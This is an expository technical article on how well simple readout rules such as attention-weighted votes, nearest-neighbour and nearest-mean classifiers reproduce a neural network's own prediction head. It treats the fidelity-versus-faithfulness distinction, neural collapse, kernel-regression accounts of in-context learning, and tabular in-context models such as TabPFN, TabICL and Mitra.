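# Measuring how faithfully a simple readout rule reproduces a neural network's own prediction head

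## Native prediction heads and the simple rules proposed in their place

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph or a row of a spreadsheet, and returns a probability for each class the input might belong to. Most of the network turns the input into long lists of numbers, and a small final component, the prediction head, turns the last of these lists into the probabilities. To understand a network, researchers often try a simpler rule in place of the head. For example, the rule might find the labelled examples whose lists of numbers most resemble those of the new input and let these examples vote on the class. If the rule gives nearly the same predictions as the head, whether it is fair to say that the network in effect predicts by voting depends on how closely the predictions match and on what "in effect" means.

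### Layers, activations and the native head

A network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a vector (a list of numbers), multiplies it by matrices of weights learned in training, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the result to the next layer. A layer's outputs for a particular input are its activations, which are called *hidden* when the layer sits between the network's input and output. We write $z$ for the hidden activations of one input at one layer. If $z$ holds 512 numbers, it is a point in a 512-dimensional space, where we can measure how far apart two inputs lie. Two inputs may be far apart at a layer near the start of the network and close together at a layer near its end.

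The *native head* is the network's own final component. In the simplest case it gives each class $c$ a score and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p(c) = \frac{\exp(w_c \cdot z + b_c)}{\sum_{c'} \exp(w_{c'} \cdot z + b_{c'})}$$

Training sets the vector $w_c$ and the number $b_c$. The *softmax* converts the scores to probabilities. Its exponentials make every score positive, and its division makes the results add up to 1. The predicted class is the one with the highest probability, the *argmax*. Some heads also contain a small network of their own. In either case, training adjusts the head and the layers below it together, and no part of this process selects for a result that is easy to describe.

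A *surrogate readout* is a simpler rule that computes a prediction from the same hidden activations, or from other internal quantities such as the attention weights discussed below. Its proponents offer it as an account of what the network does.

### Attention weights

The networks that matter most here are transformers, a design whose layers let the items in an input exchange information through *attention*. When a layer updates one item, it computes a query vector $q$ from that item's activations, and a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$ from the activations of every item $i$ it may draw on. The attention weight on item $i$ is

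$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_j \exp(q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}$$

where $d$ is the length of the vectors. The weights are positive and add up to 1. The layer then forms the weighted average $\sum_i \alpha_i v_i$ and uses it to update the item. Most layers run several such calculations side by side, each with its own learned matrices. These are *attention heads*, which despite the name have nothing to do with the prediction head.

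An attention weight of 0.9 means that one item's value vector dominates the average. The weight doesn't show what that vector contains or what later layers do with the result.

### In-context prediction on a table

An ordinary classifier is trained on labelled examples of one task. After training, it no longer needs the examples, because its weights store what it learned from them. During in-context prediction, the weights stay fixed and the network receives the labelled examples as part of its input.

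Take a table of patients, with a row for each patient, a column for each measurement and a last column for the diagnosis. A hundred rows have a diagnosis and one does not. The hundred are the *context rows*, and the one is the *query row*. An in-context model takes all 101 rows at once and returns a probability for each diagnosis the last patient might have. In the notation of Zhang, Maddix and colleagues (2025), in *Mitra*, slightly simplified, the prediction for a query row $x$ is

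$$\hat{y} = f_\theta\big((x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_n, y_n), x\big)$$

where $f_\theta$ is the network, $\theta$ its weights, and each pair $(x_i, y_i)$ a context row with its label. Since $\theta$ does not change, the same network can go on to predict the vineyard of a wine from a table of wines.

*Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller et al., 2025) describes training a tabular prediction network on around 100 million synthetic tables, each with its own made-up relation between the columns and the label. For every table, the training procedure hides some of the labels and adjusts the weights so that the network predicts them better. The network thereby learns a general method for predicting labels from labelled rows. Nobody wrote that method down, so how it works is an open question, and "similar rows vote" is one candidate answer.

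The setting also makes simple candidate rules easy to state, because the context rows pass through the network alongside the query row. Researchers can read off activations for all of these rows, and often the attention weight from the query row to each context row. With an ordinary classifier, they first have to run the training examples through the trained network to get comparable information.

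### Four surrogate readouts

Suppose a layer produces activations $z_i$ for $n$ context rows with labels $y_i$, and activations $z$ for a query row. Let $\mathbf{1}[y_i = c]$ equal 1 when row $i$ has label $c$ and 0 otherwise.

The *attention-weighted vote* adds up, for each class, the attention that the query row gives to context rows with that label. Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, write it as

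$$\hat{p}(c) = \frac{1}{H} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i^{(h)} \, \mathbf{1}[y_i = c]$$

where $H$ is the number of attention heads in the chosen layer and $\alpha_i^{(h)}$ is the weight on row $i$ in head $h$. Because the weights in each head add up to 1, the votes do too, and they can serve directly as probabilities. Compare this with what the layer itself does. The layer averages value vectors and passes the average on to further processing. The vote puts bare labels where the value vectors were and stops there.

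The *nearest-neighbour readout*, or *kNN*, ignores attention. It finds the set $N_k(z)$ of the $k$ context rows whose activations lie closest to those of the query row, and takes the majority label among them:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_c \sum_{i \in N_k(z)} \mathbf{1}[y_i = c]$$

The researcher has to choose $k$, the layer, and a measure of distance, usually Euclidean (straight-line) distance or cosine distance, which compares only the directions of two vectors.

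The rule long predates models for tables. Rajani, Krause and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations*, applied it to language models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, and they cite Papernot and McDaniel (2018), who did the same for images. Their version gives each of the $k$ neighbours a weight proportional to $\exp(-d_i/T)$, where $d_i$ is its squared distance from the query and $T$ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. If $k$ covers all the labelled examples, this has exactly the form of an attention-weighted vote. The only difference is that the weights come from distances the researcher computes afterwards instead of from the network's own attention.

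The *prototype readout* works with whole classes. It averages the activations of the $n_c$ context rows in each class and assigns the query row to the class with the nearest average:

$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{n_c} \sum_{i:\, y_i = c} z_i, \qquad \hat{y} = \arg\min_c \, \mathrm{dist}(z, \mu_c)$$

To get probabilities from this rule, Biloš and colleagues apply a softmax to the negative distances.

The *linear probe* is a linear classifier that a researcher fits to the activations of one layer:

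$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_c \, W_c \cdot z$$

The researcher fits the probe's weights $W_c$ by logistic regression on labelled rows, then scores the probe on held-out rows. The formula is almost the same as that of the simple native head above, but the head's weights were trained with the rest of the network, while the probe's weights are fitted separately to the data at hand after the network is finished. A probe can therefore pick up structure in the activations that the network never uses, or succeed on structure that would be there without any training. To check for the latter, Biloš and colleagues fit the same probe to a copy of the model with random weights.

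### An example with five rows

The rules can disagree even on very small problems. Suppose that the activations are just two numbers long, that the query row sits at $(1, 0)$, and that there are five context rows in two classes, A and B. Suppose also that the layer has one attention head, whose query and key vectors are simply the activations themselves. The attention formula, with $d = 2$, then gives these weights:

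| Context row | Label | Activations | Distance from query | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | (1, 1) | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 2 | A | (0, 1) | 1.41 | 0.05 |
| 3 | B | (3, 0) | 2.00 | 0.42 |
| 4 | B | (3, 1) | 2.24 | 0.42 |
| 5 | B | (−2, 0) | 3.00 | 0.01 |

In the vote, class A gets 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15 and class B gets 0.42 + 0.42 + 0.01 = 0.85, so the result is B. For kNN with $k = 3$, the nearest rows are 1, 2 and 3, with labels A, A and B, so the result is A.

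The two rules give different results because they measure similarity differently. Attention depends on the product $q \cdot k_i$, which grows when $k_i$ is long and points the same way as the query. Rows 3 and 4 are long and point roughly the right way, so they get most of the attention even though rows 1 and 2 are closer to the query. In a real transformer, the learned query and key matrices can make attention differ from distance much more than in this example.

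Small choices can also change the prediction. With $k = 5$, kNN uses every row and switches to B. The prototype rule also gives B, because the average of the A rows, $(0.5, 1)$, is 1.12 from the query, while the average of the B rows, about $(1.33, 0.33)$, is only 0.47 away. The B average is much closer to the query than any single B row is.

The table does not determine whether the native head would return A or B, because that depends on the head's own weights.

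### Accuracy, fidelity and faithfulness

There are three things one might want to know about a surrogate, and it is common to establish one and assert another.

A simple rule's *accuracy* is how often it gives the true label. Its *fidelity* is how closely its outputs match those of the native head, including the cases where the head is wrong. The rule is *faithful*, in the sense of internal causes, if the network reaches its prediction in the way the rule describes.

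Researchers extracting readable rules from trained networks already distinguished accuracy from fidelity in the 1990s. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) presented TREPAN, an algorithm that approximates a network with a decision tree, a flowchart of simple tests on the input. TREPAN labels the training examples with the network's predictions instead of the true labels, and it generates extra inputs for the network to classify wherever the tree needs more data. It first expands the branch that offers the largest gain in fidelity, which it estimates by multiplying the share of inputs that reach the branch by the share of those inputs on which the tree and network still disagree.

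Craven and Shavlik defined accuracy as the percentage of test examples that the tree classifies correctly, and fidelity as the percentage on which the tree and the network agree. Their results show that both measures are needed, because fidelity can differ between datasets even when the accuracy gap between network and tree is about the same. On a heart-disease dataset, the network was 84.5% accurate and the tree 81.8%, a gap of 2.7 percentage points, and fidelity was 94.1%. On a dataset of promoters (stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins), the network was 90.6% accurate and the tree 87.6%, a gap of 3.0 points, but fidelity was only 85.7%.

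The promoter data has two classes, so whenever the tree and the network disagree, exactly one of them is right. They disagree on 14.3% of the examples, and the network's accuracy is 3.0 points higher, so the network alone is right on roughly 9% of examples and the tree alone on roughly 6%. Most of this disagreement cancels out when only accuracies are compared, so a surrogate can come close to a network's accuracy while making rather different mistakes.

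Fidelity does not establish faithfulness either. TREPAN treats the network as a black box and never looks at its activations, and Craven and Shavlik note that it could also extract a tree from a nearest-neighbour classifier. Even if that tree matched the classifier on every test example, we would not conclude that the classifier works by following a decision tree, because we know how it was written to work. We lack that knowledge of a trained network, so the same inference is more tempting there, but it is no better justified.

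Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an interpretation faithful when it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. They separate this from *plausibility*, which is how convincing people find the interpretation. A vote among similar cases is very plausible because it resembles what a doctor or a judge might do, but its plausibility is not evidence that a given network makes predictions this way.

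Jacovi and Goldberg then ask what researchers have to assume in order to test faithfulness. One common assumption, which they call the Model Assumption, is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. This combines two claims. The first, that the same reasoning leads to the same predictions, is hard to dispute, and it is enough to refute a surrogate. If the rule and the head give different predictions, the rule is not a complete account of the head. The second, that the same predictions imply the same reasoning, is much stronger, and anyone who argues from matching outputs to matching computation needs it. The five-row example is evidence against this second claim, because the vote and the prototype rule both return B, but the vote adds up attention while the prototype rule measures distances to averages. Agreement over thousands of varied inputs is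 better evidence than agreement on one, but it doesn't rule out other mechanisms that would give the same outputs on those inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg present the assumption as one the field relies on, and leave the debate over its merits for later.

They argue that tests of faithfulness should not use the true labels, since an interpretation should explain a model's wrong predictions as well as its right ones. By that standard, a small gap in accuracy between a surrogate readout and the native head is weak support for the surrogate. They also warn against assuming that any method is inherently interpretable. Researchers had treated attention weights as built-in explanations, for example, until later work cast doubt on them. The same mistake is easy to make with an attention-weighted vote. Its weights come from inside the network, but that doesn't show that the network uses them to count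 labels.

Finally, they think it is unproductive to classify interpretations as either faithful or unfaithful. Any interpretation simpler than the model leaves something out, so the two will disagree on some inputs, and a determined critic will find them. They think it is better to ask how faithful the interpretation is, and for which models, tasks and regions of the input space. This seems right for surrogate readouts, provided that a high score for matching the model's outputs is not taken as a high score for capturing their internal causes.

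### Three models for tables and the rules proposed for them

The most detailed test of surrogate readouts so far is the audit by Biloš and colleagues at Morgan Stanley, which covers three transformers that predict in context on tables. TabPFNv2 (Hollmann and colleagues) keeps a separate vector for each cell of the table, or for a small group of cells, and alternates between attention across the columns of a row and attention across the rows of a column. The audit excludes newer versions, including Prior Labs' TabPFN-2.5, because of their licences. TabICLv2 (Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) first compresses each row into a single vector. Twelve further layers then relate the rows to one another, and a two-layer network serves as the native head. Mitra, from Zhang and colleagues at Amazon, resembles TabPFNv2 but stores each row's label in its own slot and has no built-in marker for column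 order. For TabPFNv2 and Mitra, Biloš and colleagues propose an attention-weighted vote at layer 9 of 12. Mitra's attention between rows runs separately for each column, so its vote also averages over columns. For TabICLv2, they propose the prototype readout on the final layer's activations.

The audit runs all three on the same 49 classification datasets. Forty-two come from OpenML, a public repository, three come from the software library scikit-learn, and four are synthetic, including a control with random labels. The datasets are small by industrial standards (150 to 2,000 rows) and have two to ten classes. For the real datasets, four fifths of the rows serve as context and the rest as queries. The native head and the surrogates generally use the same split, so that differences between them do not come from one getting easier rows.

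The audit makes two different claims about its rules. Its discussion of readouts begins with the statement that pinning down the readout reveals "what each model actually computes", which is a claim about faithfulness. It ends with the statement that the rules are "not claims about internal computation" but simple descriptions that reproduce input-output behaviour, which is a claim about fidelity. The audit's formal test for a "faithful surrogate" covers both, because three of its four parts compare the rule with the head and the fourth requires the rule to survive an intervention on the network's internals. Where the evidence consists of matching outputs, it is safer to hold the audit to the fidelity claim, since the faithfulness claim needs the interventions.

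## Theory: when a vote or a nearest-neighbour rule must match the head

For some networks, we can prove algebraically that a simple rule and the native head will choose the same class. Trained networks rarely meet the proof's strict conditions exactly, but working through those conditions shows where mismatches come from and which inputs are likely to produce them.

### When the vote must give the head's class

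Take a layer with a single attention head, and suppose that a context row's value vector depends only on the row's label, so that every row of class $c$ has the same value vector $u_c$. The weighted average that the layer computes then simplifies to

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i v_i = \sum_c \Big(\sum_{i:\, y_i = c} \alpha_i\Big) u_c = \sum_c \hat{p}(c)\, u_c$$

The bracket is the total attention on rows of class $c$, which is exactly the attention-weighted vote $\hat{p}(c)$.

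Suppose that the vectors $u_c$ are orthogonal (at right angles to one another) and all have length $r$, and that the native head scores class $c$ by taking the dot product of this average with $u_c$. The dot product of two different class vectors is zero, so class $c$ gets the score $r^2 \hat{p}(c)$, and the class with the most votes gets the highest score. The softmax preserves the order of the scores, so that class is the prediction unless something else later in the network changes the order.

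Orthogonality is more than the argument needs. Let the head score class $c$ with a vector $w_c$, and suppose only that $w_c \cdot u_{c'}$ equals some number $a$ when $c = c'$ and a smaller number $b$ otherwise. Since the votes add up to 1, the score is

$$s_c = a\,\hat{p}(c) + b\,(1 - \hat{p}(c)) = b + (a - b)\,\hat{p}(c)$$

This still rises with the vote, so the vote and the head still choose the same class.

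The guarantee covers the predicted class but not the probabilities. If two classes split the vote 0.8 to 0.2, the softmax gives the winner a probability of 0.65 when $a - b = 1$ and 0.998 when $a - b = 10$. The head's probabilities would equal the votes only if the scores were the logarithms of the votes (up to a shared constant), because the softmax exponentiates the scores.

### What the vote leaves out

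In a real transformer, other things feed into the scores as well. Let $\delta_c$ stand for everything that contributes to the score of class $c$ apart from the vote:

$$s_c = b + (a - b)\,\hat{p}(c) + \delta_c$$

The vote's winner $c^*$ is also the head's choice if, for every other class $c$,

$$(a - b)\big(\hat{p}(c^*) - \hat{p}(c)\big) > \delta_c - \delta_{c^*}$$

The vote can leave out a lot and still match the head wherever its winner has a big lead. We should expect the mismatches among the close votes, so a dataset with few close votes will make the rule look faithful.

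One part of $\delta_c$ comes from the value vectors, which may depend on more than the label. In the earlier example with five rows, class A got 0.15 of the vote and class B got 0.85, mostly from two outlying rows with 0.42 each. If the network has learned to discount outliers by making those two rows' value vectors a tenth as long as the others, B's total falls to 0.042 + 0.042 + 0.01 = 0.094, and A wins. Value vectors can also carry the labels of other rows, because context rows exchange information in the layers below. Mitra's attention between columns similarly mixes the label slot with the feature slots before the vote, which Biloš and colleagues think is the likely reason the vote is 4.5 percentage points less accurate than Mitra's native head.

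Another part comes from the *residual stream*, the running total formed as each transformer layer adds its output to an item's existing activations instead of replacing them. If the query row holds activations $z$ before the layer, they contribute $w_c \cdot z$ to the score of class $c$. By layer 9, many earlier layers could have added information from labelled rows to the query row, so $z$ could already contain a prediction.

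After the attention step, each layer passes every item through a small nonlinear network, a *multilayer perceptron* (MLP). An MLP can in principle turn the average into anything, including scores in a different order. Biloš and colleagues find that the vote tracks TabPFNv2 less well as the number of classes grows, and they attribute the rest of the signal to the MLPs in layers 9 to 11. This claim can be tested by knocking out those MLPs.

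Finally, the surrogate averages the attention heads' votes equally, but the network may scale each head's contribution by its own factor $g_h$, so that the score is proportional to $\sum_h g_h\, \hat{p}_h(c)$. If class A of two gets 0.9 of the vote in one head and 0.3 in another, the equal average is 0.6 and A wins. If the second head counts three times as much as the first, A's share is $(0.9 + 3 \times 0.3)/4 = 0.45$ and A loses. Using a single head can't avoid this problem in TabPFNv2, where Biloš and colleagues found the vote signal spread across all six heads of layer 9.

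### The nearest-mean rule is a linear classifier

The prototype readout looks rather different from a native head, since it measures distances and the head multiplies vectors. Expanding the squared distance shows that they are closely related:

$$\|z - \mu_c\|^2 = \|z\|^2 - 2\,\mu_c \cdot z + \|\mu_c\|^2$$

The term $\|z\|^2$ is the same for every class, so it has no effect on which class is nearest. Dropping it and dividing by $-2$ gives

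$$\arg\min_c \|z - \mu_c\| = \arg\max_c \Big(\mu_c \cdot z - \tfrac{1}{2}\|\mu_c\|^2\Big)$$

This is a linear classifier whose weights are the class means and whose biases are $-\tfrac{1}{2}\|\mu_c\|^2$. In the five-row example, class A scores $0.5 - 0.625 = -0.125$ and class B scores $1.333 - 0.944 = 0.389$, so B wins, as it did when we measured distances.

A linear native head therefore makes the same decision as the prototype rule on every input if its weights and biases have these values. Multiplying all the scores by a positive number, or adding the same vector to every $w_c$, preserves the match because neither changes the order of the scores. With any other weights, the two rules disagree somewhere in activation space, though perhaps not on any input that occurs in practice.

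The same kind of algebra connects the prototype rule to the vote. When attention is diffuse, the products $q \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d}$ are close to zero, and we can replace $\exp(x)$ by $1 + x$. The vote for class $c$ is then approximately proportional to

$$n_c \Big(1 + \frac{q \cdot \bar{k}_c}{\sqrt{d}}\Big)$$

where $n_c$ is the number of context rows in the class and $\bar{k}_c$ is the average of their key vectors. If the classes are the same size and their average keys have the same length, the winner is the class whose average key is nearest to the query vector, so the vote acts as a prototype rule. If the classes differ in size, $n_c$ dominates and the largest class tends to win. When attention is very sharp, almost all the weight falls on one row, and the vote acts as a nearest-neighbour rule with $k = 1$ and the product $q \cdot k_i$ as the measure of similarity.

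Both extremes appear in the audit. In layer 9 of TabPFNv2, the largest attention weight averages 0.925, so the vote nearly copies the label of one row. TabICLv2 has no sharp attention at any layer. A vote over its attention weights is only 47.0% accurate, about the same as always choosing the most common class, as expected from the formula for diffuse attention.

kNN has no linear formula in general, because its boundaries bend around individual rows. But if all the context rows within each class have the same activations, the $k$ rows nearest to any query all belong to the class with the nearest mean, as long as $k$ is no larger than the smallest class. kNN then gives the same answer as the prototype rule. If the head's weights also line up with the means, the head, kNN and the prototype rule agree on every input.

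### Neural collapse

Image classifiers approach this situation when training goes on for long enough. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three well-known types of image network on seven datasets with the same number of images in each class. They kept training long after the networks classified practically every training image correctly, and tracked the activations that enter the native head. Four things happened together, which they call *neural collapse*:

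- The activations of training images shrink towards the mean of their class.
- The class means, measured from the overall mean $\mu_G$, approach equal lengths and equal angles. With $C$ classes, the cosine of the angle between any two approaches $-1/(C-1)$, which is as far apart as they can all be at once.
- The head's weight vectors line up with these centred means, up to a common scale.
- The head's decisions approach those of the nearest-mean rule.

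The last of these properties follows from the two before it if the biases also centre the activations on $\mu_G$. With $w_c = \beta(\mu_c - \mu_G)$ and $\beta > 0$, class $c$ then scores $\beta(\mu_c - \mu_G) \cdot (z - \mu_G)$ plus a constant. The centred means have equal lengths, so by the expansion above, the class with the nearest mean scores highest. Papyan and colleagues also prove that the first two properties imply the other two if the head is the best linear classifier for the collapsed activations, whether "best" means least squared error or largest margin between the classes.

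They computed the class means from training images, then measured the mismatch as the share of test images whose activations the head and the nearest-mean rule assigned to different classes. This share, which equals one minus the argmax agreement, fell towards zero as training went on.

That result needs explaining, because activations of test images do not collapse. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, divided the variation within classes by the variation between class means, separately for training and test images. The ratio became very small on training images in most of their experiments, but it didn't on test images. With larger training sets, the activations of test images collapsed more and those of training images collapsed less. Hui and colleagues also argue that full collapse on test data is impossible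 in practice, because one could then read off the best possible classifier from a network trained on ten examples.

The two findings are compatible. The derivation above does not require $z$ to lie near a class mean. If the weights line up with means of equal length, the head and the nearest-mean rule agree on every input, however scattered the activations are. In a real network the alignment is only approximate, and the leftover part of each $w_c$, like $\delta_c$ in the vote, can change the decision only near a boundary. Scattered test activations fall near a boundary more often than collapsed training activations do. Agreement on training data will therefore tend to overstate how well the nearest-mean rule matches the head, and Papyan and colleagues were right to use test images.

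Collapse is not a sign of a good network either. According to the review *Neural Collapse* (2022), Zhu and colleagues found that networks that all collapsed in training could differ in test performance. Hui and colleagues point out that models trained for less than one pass through their data can perform just as well without collapse on the training set.

It is unclear how far this theory carries over to tables. Models such as TabICLv2 train on synthetic tables, with no obvious counterpart to a long phase of training with no errors left. Training can also fit an image classifier's head to a single set of class means, whereas TabICLv2 has one fixed head and class means that change with every table. For the prototype rule to match that head, the layers below the head must map the rows of class 1 to much the same region of activation space, whatever the table is about. They seem to do this,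 since Biloš and colleagues found that the prototype rule, kNN and a refitted linear head all came within 1.1 percentage points of TabICLv2's own accuracy. But the algebra does not guarantee the match, because TabICLv2's native head is a two-layer network rather than a linear one.

### Why language models do not collapse

A language model is also a classifier, with a class for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, note that it meets none of the usual conditions for neural collapse. Their models choose among 29,233 tokens but have at most 1,024 numbers in each activation vector, and the class means can all be at equal angles only if the number of classes is at most one more than the number of dimensions. Some tokens are far more common than others, and training stops after a few passes through the data. The same context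 can also have different continuations. Over half of their training sequences start with "Once upon a time", but a comma follows in only three quarters of these.

One study trained 230 small models on simple children's stories and compared the native head with the nearest-mean rule on held-out text. The two agreed far more often than chance, and agreement generally rose with model size and longer training. However, the head's weights did not come to line up with the class means as the models grew. Rising agreement alone therefore does not show that the head is turning into a nearest-mean rule in the way that Papyan and colleagues describe for images.

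Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, argues that bigger models and more training will not remove the remaining spread, because it stores information that the model needs. Abrahao tested 14 published language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In 13 of them, 79–91% of the variance in late activations was between contexts with the same next token, and there was no consistent trend with size. Abrahao also proves that, for categories of two tokens, the spread within a category must be at least proportional to the information that the context provides about which of the two comes next. For larger categories, this lower limit is a conjecture. As with test images, spread alone does not rule out agreement between the head and the nearest-mean rule, but it makes disagreement more likely when weights and means do not line up.

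Abrahao also points out that, after centring, the average cosine between $K$ means of equal length is always exactly $-1/(K-1)$, whatever their arrangement, because centred vectors add up to zero. An average cosine near this value is therefore no evidence of equal angles, and Abrahao withdraws earlier results that relied on it. Papyan and colleagues avoid this problem because they measured the spread of the cosines and their average absolute deviation from $-1/(C-1)$, neither of which is determined by centring.

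### In-context learning as kernel regression

Neural collapse is about heads that compare an input with class means. For a vote over individual examples, the corresponding theory is *kernel regression*, an old statistical method that predicts a weighted average of known labels:

$$\hat{y}(x) = \frac{\sum_i K(x, x_i)\, y_i}{\sum_i K(x, x_i)}$$

The kernel $K$ measures how similar two inputs are. With $K = \exp(q \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})$ and labels written as vectors with a single 1, this is the attention-weighted vote for one head.

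Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression*, asked whether language models do something like this when a prompt contains labelled examples. They first assumed that the training text comes from a mixture of hidden Markov models, in which an unseen state changes from word to word and determines the probabilities of the next word. Under this assumption, they bounded the difference between kernel regression and the ideal Bayesian prediction from the prompt. One part of the bound shrinks as the number of examples grows, but the other does not and depends on how much the task differs from the training text. Even with unlimited examples, the bound therefore guarantees a close match only on tasks that resemble the training data.

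The theorem also doesn't describe what a trained transformer does. Han and colleagues relate the theorem to transformers through what they call a loose analogy, in which the kernel corresponds to attention and the labels correspond to the value vectors. The vote derivation assumed the second correspondence, so it needs evidence. They found that a simple regression could recover an example's label from its value vectors. This shows that the value vectors contain the label, but the derivation also requires that nothing else in them affects the score.

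The paper then tests the vote directly on GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers of 16 attention heads. For each attention head, it takes the largest attention weight within each example in the prompt and uses these weights in a vote over the labels. On SST-2, a set of film reviews to classify as positive or negative, the best attention head's vote matches 89.2% of GPT-J's predictions, although the summary table gives 86.4%. On five other tasks, the best head matches between 62.8% and 83.6%. These figures come from picking the best of 448 heads separately for each task. When the same head is used for every task, the match on a second set of film reviews drops from 83.6% to 71.4%.

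Another result from Han and colleagues counts against the theory more than they acknowledge. They ran kernel regression on the features of individual heads and compared its predictions with the true labels. On MNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the best head reached 97.4% accuracy, while GPT-J itself reached 38.3%. They take such accuracies as support for their kernels. But if both figures are for the same examples, the rule and the model can agree on at most 41% of them. The activations evidently contained information that GPT-J did not use, so a readout that uses it does not explain GPT-J's predictions.

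They acknowledge two other difficulties. Kernel regression ignores the order of the examples, but language models are sensitive to it. Language models also predict surprisingly well when the labels in the prompt are random, even though random labels should make a vote fail. The first difficulty matters much less for tables, because the models in the audit give essentially the same prediction when the context rows are shuffled.

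Collins, Parulekar and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Transformers*, made the kernel view more specific by studying a softmax attention unit trained on regression tasks. They show that the unit learns to average over a window of nearby examples, and that the window is wider when the training tasks have noisier labels or functions that change more slowly. Training sets the kernel's width, which a researcher using kNN has to choose by hand.

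The competitor is gradient descent, in which the network improves a provisional prediction over several steps. Wang, Convertino and colleagues, in *On Understanding Attention-Based In-Context Learning for Categorical Data*, construct a network of attention blocks that carries this out exactly for class labels. In the standard form of the method, each step changes the score $f_c$ of class $c$ by

$$f_c(x) \leftarrow f_c(x) + \eta \sum_i K(x, x_i)\,\big(\mathbf{1}[y_i = c] - p_c(x_i)\big)$$

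where $\eta$ is the step size and $p_c(x_i)$ is the current predicted probability of class $c$ for example $i$. At the start, every class has probability $1/C$. The first step therefore adds up the kernel weights for each class and subtracts the same amount from all of them, which gives the same winner as a vote. In later steps, examples that the network already predicts well count for less, and the winner can change. A vote may thus agree with such a network on most inputs while describing only the first step of what it does.

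### Models that vote by construction

Some recent models for tables avoid the question of whether the head resembles a vote, because their designers made the head a vote. The most prominent is TabPFN-3. Versions up to 2.6 ended in an MLP with a fixed number of outputs. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes a replacement, the retrieval decoder, which computes

$$p(c) = \frac{1}{H} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i^{(h)}\, \mathbf{1}[y_i = c]$$

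The surrogate that Biloš and colleagues propose for TabPFNv2 uses the same formula. The decoder computes the attention weights in the usual way, taking query vectors from the query row's final activations and key vectors from the context rows' final activations. The model then clips $p(c)$ to keep it away from zero and takes the logarithm. A softmax would turn this back into $p(c)$, so the class and the probabilities match the vote, apart from the effect of the clip. Prior Labs chose the design mainly so that the model could handle many classes (up to 160 in the released version).

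TabPFN-3 normally combines several *estimators*, which are runs of the network on differently transformed and shuffled versions of the table. Whether the final output is still exactly a vote depends on how the runs are averaged. The transformations change the attention weights, but each run is still a vote. Averaging the runs' probabilities also gives a vote, whose weights are the averages of the weights in each run. The result is no longer exactly a vote if the logarithms of the probabilities are averaged instead. For example, if there are two classes, A and B, and three runs give A probabilities of 0.99, 0.2 and 0.2, the average probability of A is 0.46, so B wins. Averaging the logarithms and applying the softmax gives A a probability of 0.65, so A wins.

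Prior Labs also offers two forms of post-processing. Temperature scaling divides the scores by a constant before the softmax. In a single run this changes the probabilities but not the winning class, although it can change the winner if it is applied before averaging over runs. Threshold tuning changes the cut-off for predicting a class to improve a chosen metric, so the model can return a label that lost the vote.

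In a tutorial in Prior Labs' documentation, Eliott Kalfon reads out the decoder's weights on a table of heart patients, with 200 context rows and 70 query rows. Each query row has one weight for every context row, and the weights for a class add up to its share of the vote. Kalfon calls these weights exact and says they explain the model's computation. This is true of the last step, but the context rows' labels also enter the earlier layers, so the weights depend on the labels. Flipping the label of a row with a weight of 0.1 might not move 0.1 of the vote to the other class, because all the weights might change.

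Koshil, Feurer and Eggensperger had earlier trained a model with this kind of head in *In-Context Learning of Soft Nearest Neighbor Classifiers for Intelligible Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), which Prior Labs cites as an inspiration. Their model, SoftKNN-ICL, is a 12-layer transformer that ends in a single attention-weighted vote. They tested it on 30 datasets of up to 2,000 rows and measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking of the classes. SoftKNN-ICL scored 0.880, compared with 0.882 for TabForestPFN, a conventional model trained on the same kind of synthetic data, and 0.886 for the original TabPFN.

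In *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026) converted an existing model instead of training a new one. Their method, KernelICL, replaces the native head of TabICL, the predecessor of TabICLv2, with a kernel and fine-tunes the result. They tried a dot-product kernel like that of attention, a Gaussian kernel that depends on distance, and kNN. For a fair comparison, they also fine-tuned TabICL in the same way with an ordinary MLP head.

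KernelICL addresses a problem that also affects distance-based surrogates. In TabICL, context rows carry their labels and query rows do not, so two identical rows get different activations depending on their role. The distance between a query row and a context row then reflects their roles as well as their contents. KernelICL passes the context rows through the last stage a second time as if they were queries, and compares the resulting activations with those of the actual queries. Without this step, the accuracy of the kNN version fell from 82.79% to 82.52%. A kNN or prototype readout on an unmodified network may similarly fail to match the head because the activations of context and query rows lie in different regions, even if the network does rely on similarity.

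| Model | Final step | Result | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoftKNN-ICL | Vote over all rows | AUC 0.880 | 0.882 (TabForestPFN) |
| SoftKNN-ICL | Vote over top 10 rows | AUC 0.861 | 0.882 (TabForestPFN) |
| SoftKNN-ICL | Vote over top 5 rows | AUC 0.846 | 0.882 (TabForestPFN) |
| KernelICL | Dot-product kernel | 82.88% accuracy | 82.91% (MLP head) |
| KernelICL | Gaussian kernel | 82.87% accuracy | 82.91% (MLP head) |
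| KernelICL | kNN, $k$ tuned for each dataset | 82.79% accuracy | 82.91% (MLP head) |
| KernelICL | kNN, $k = 5$ | 81.28% accuracy | 82.91% (MLP head) |

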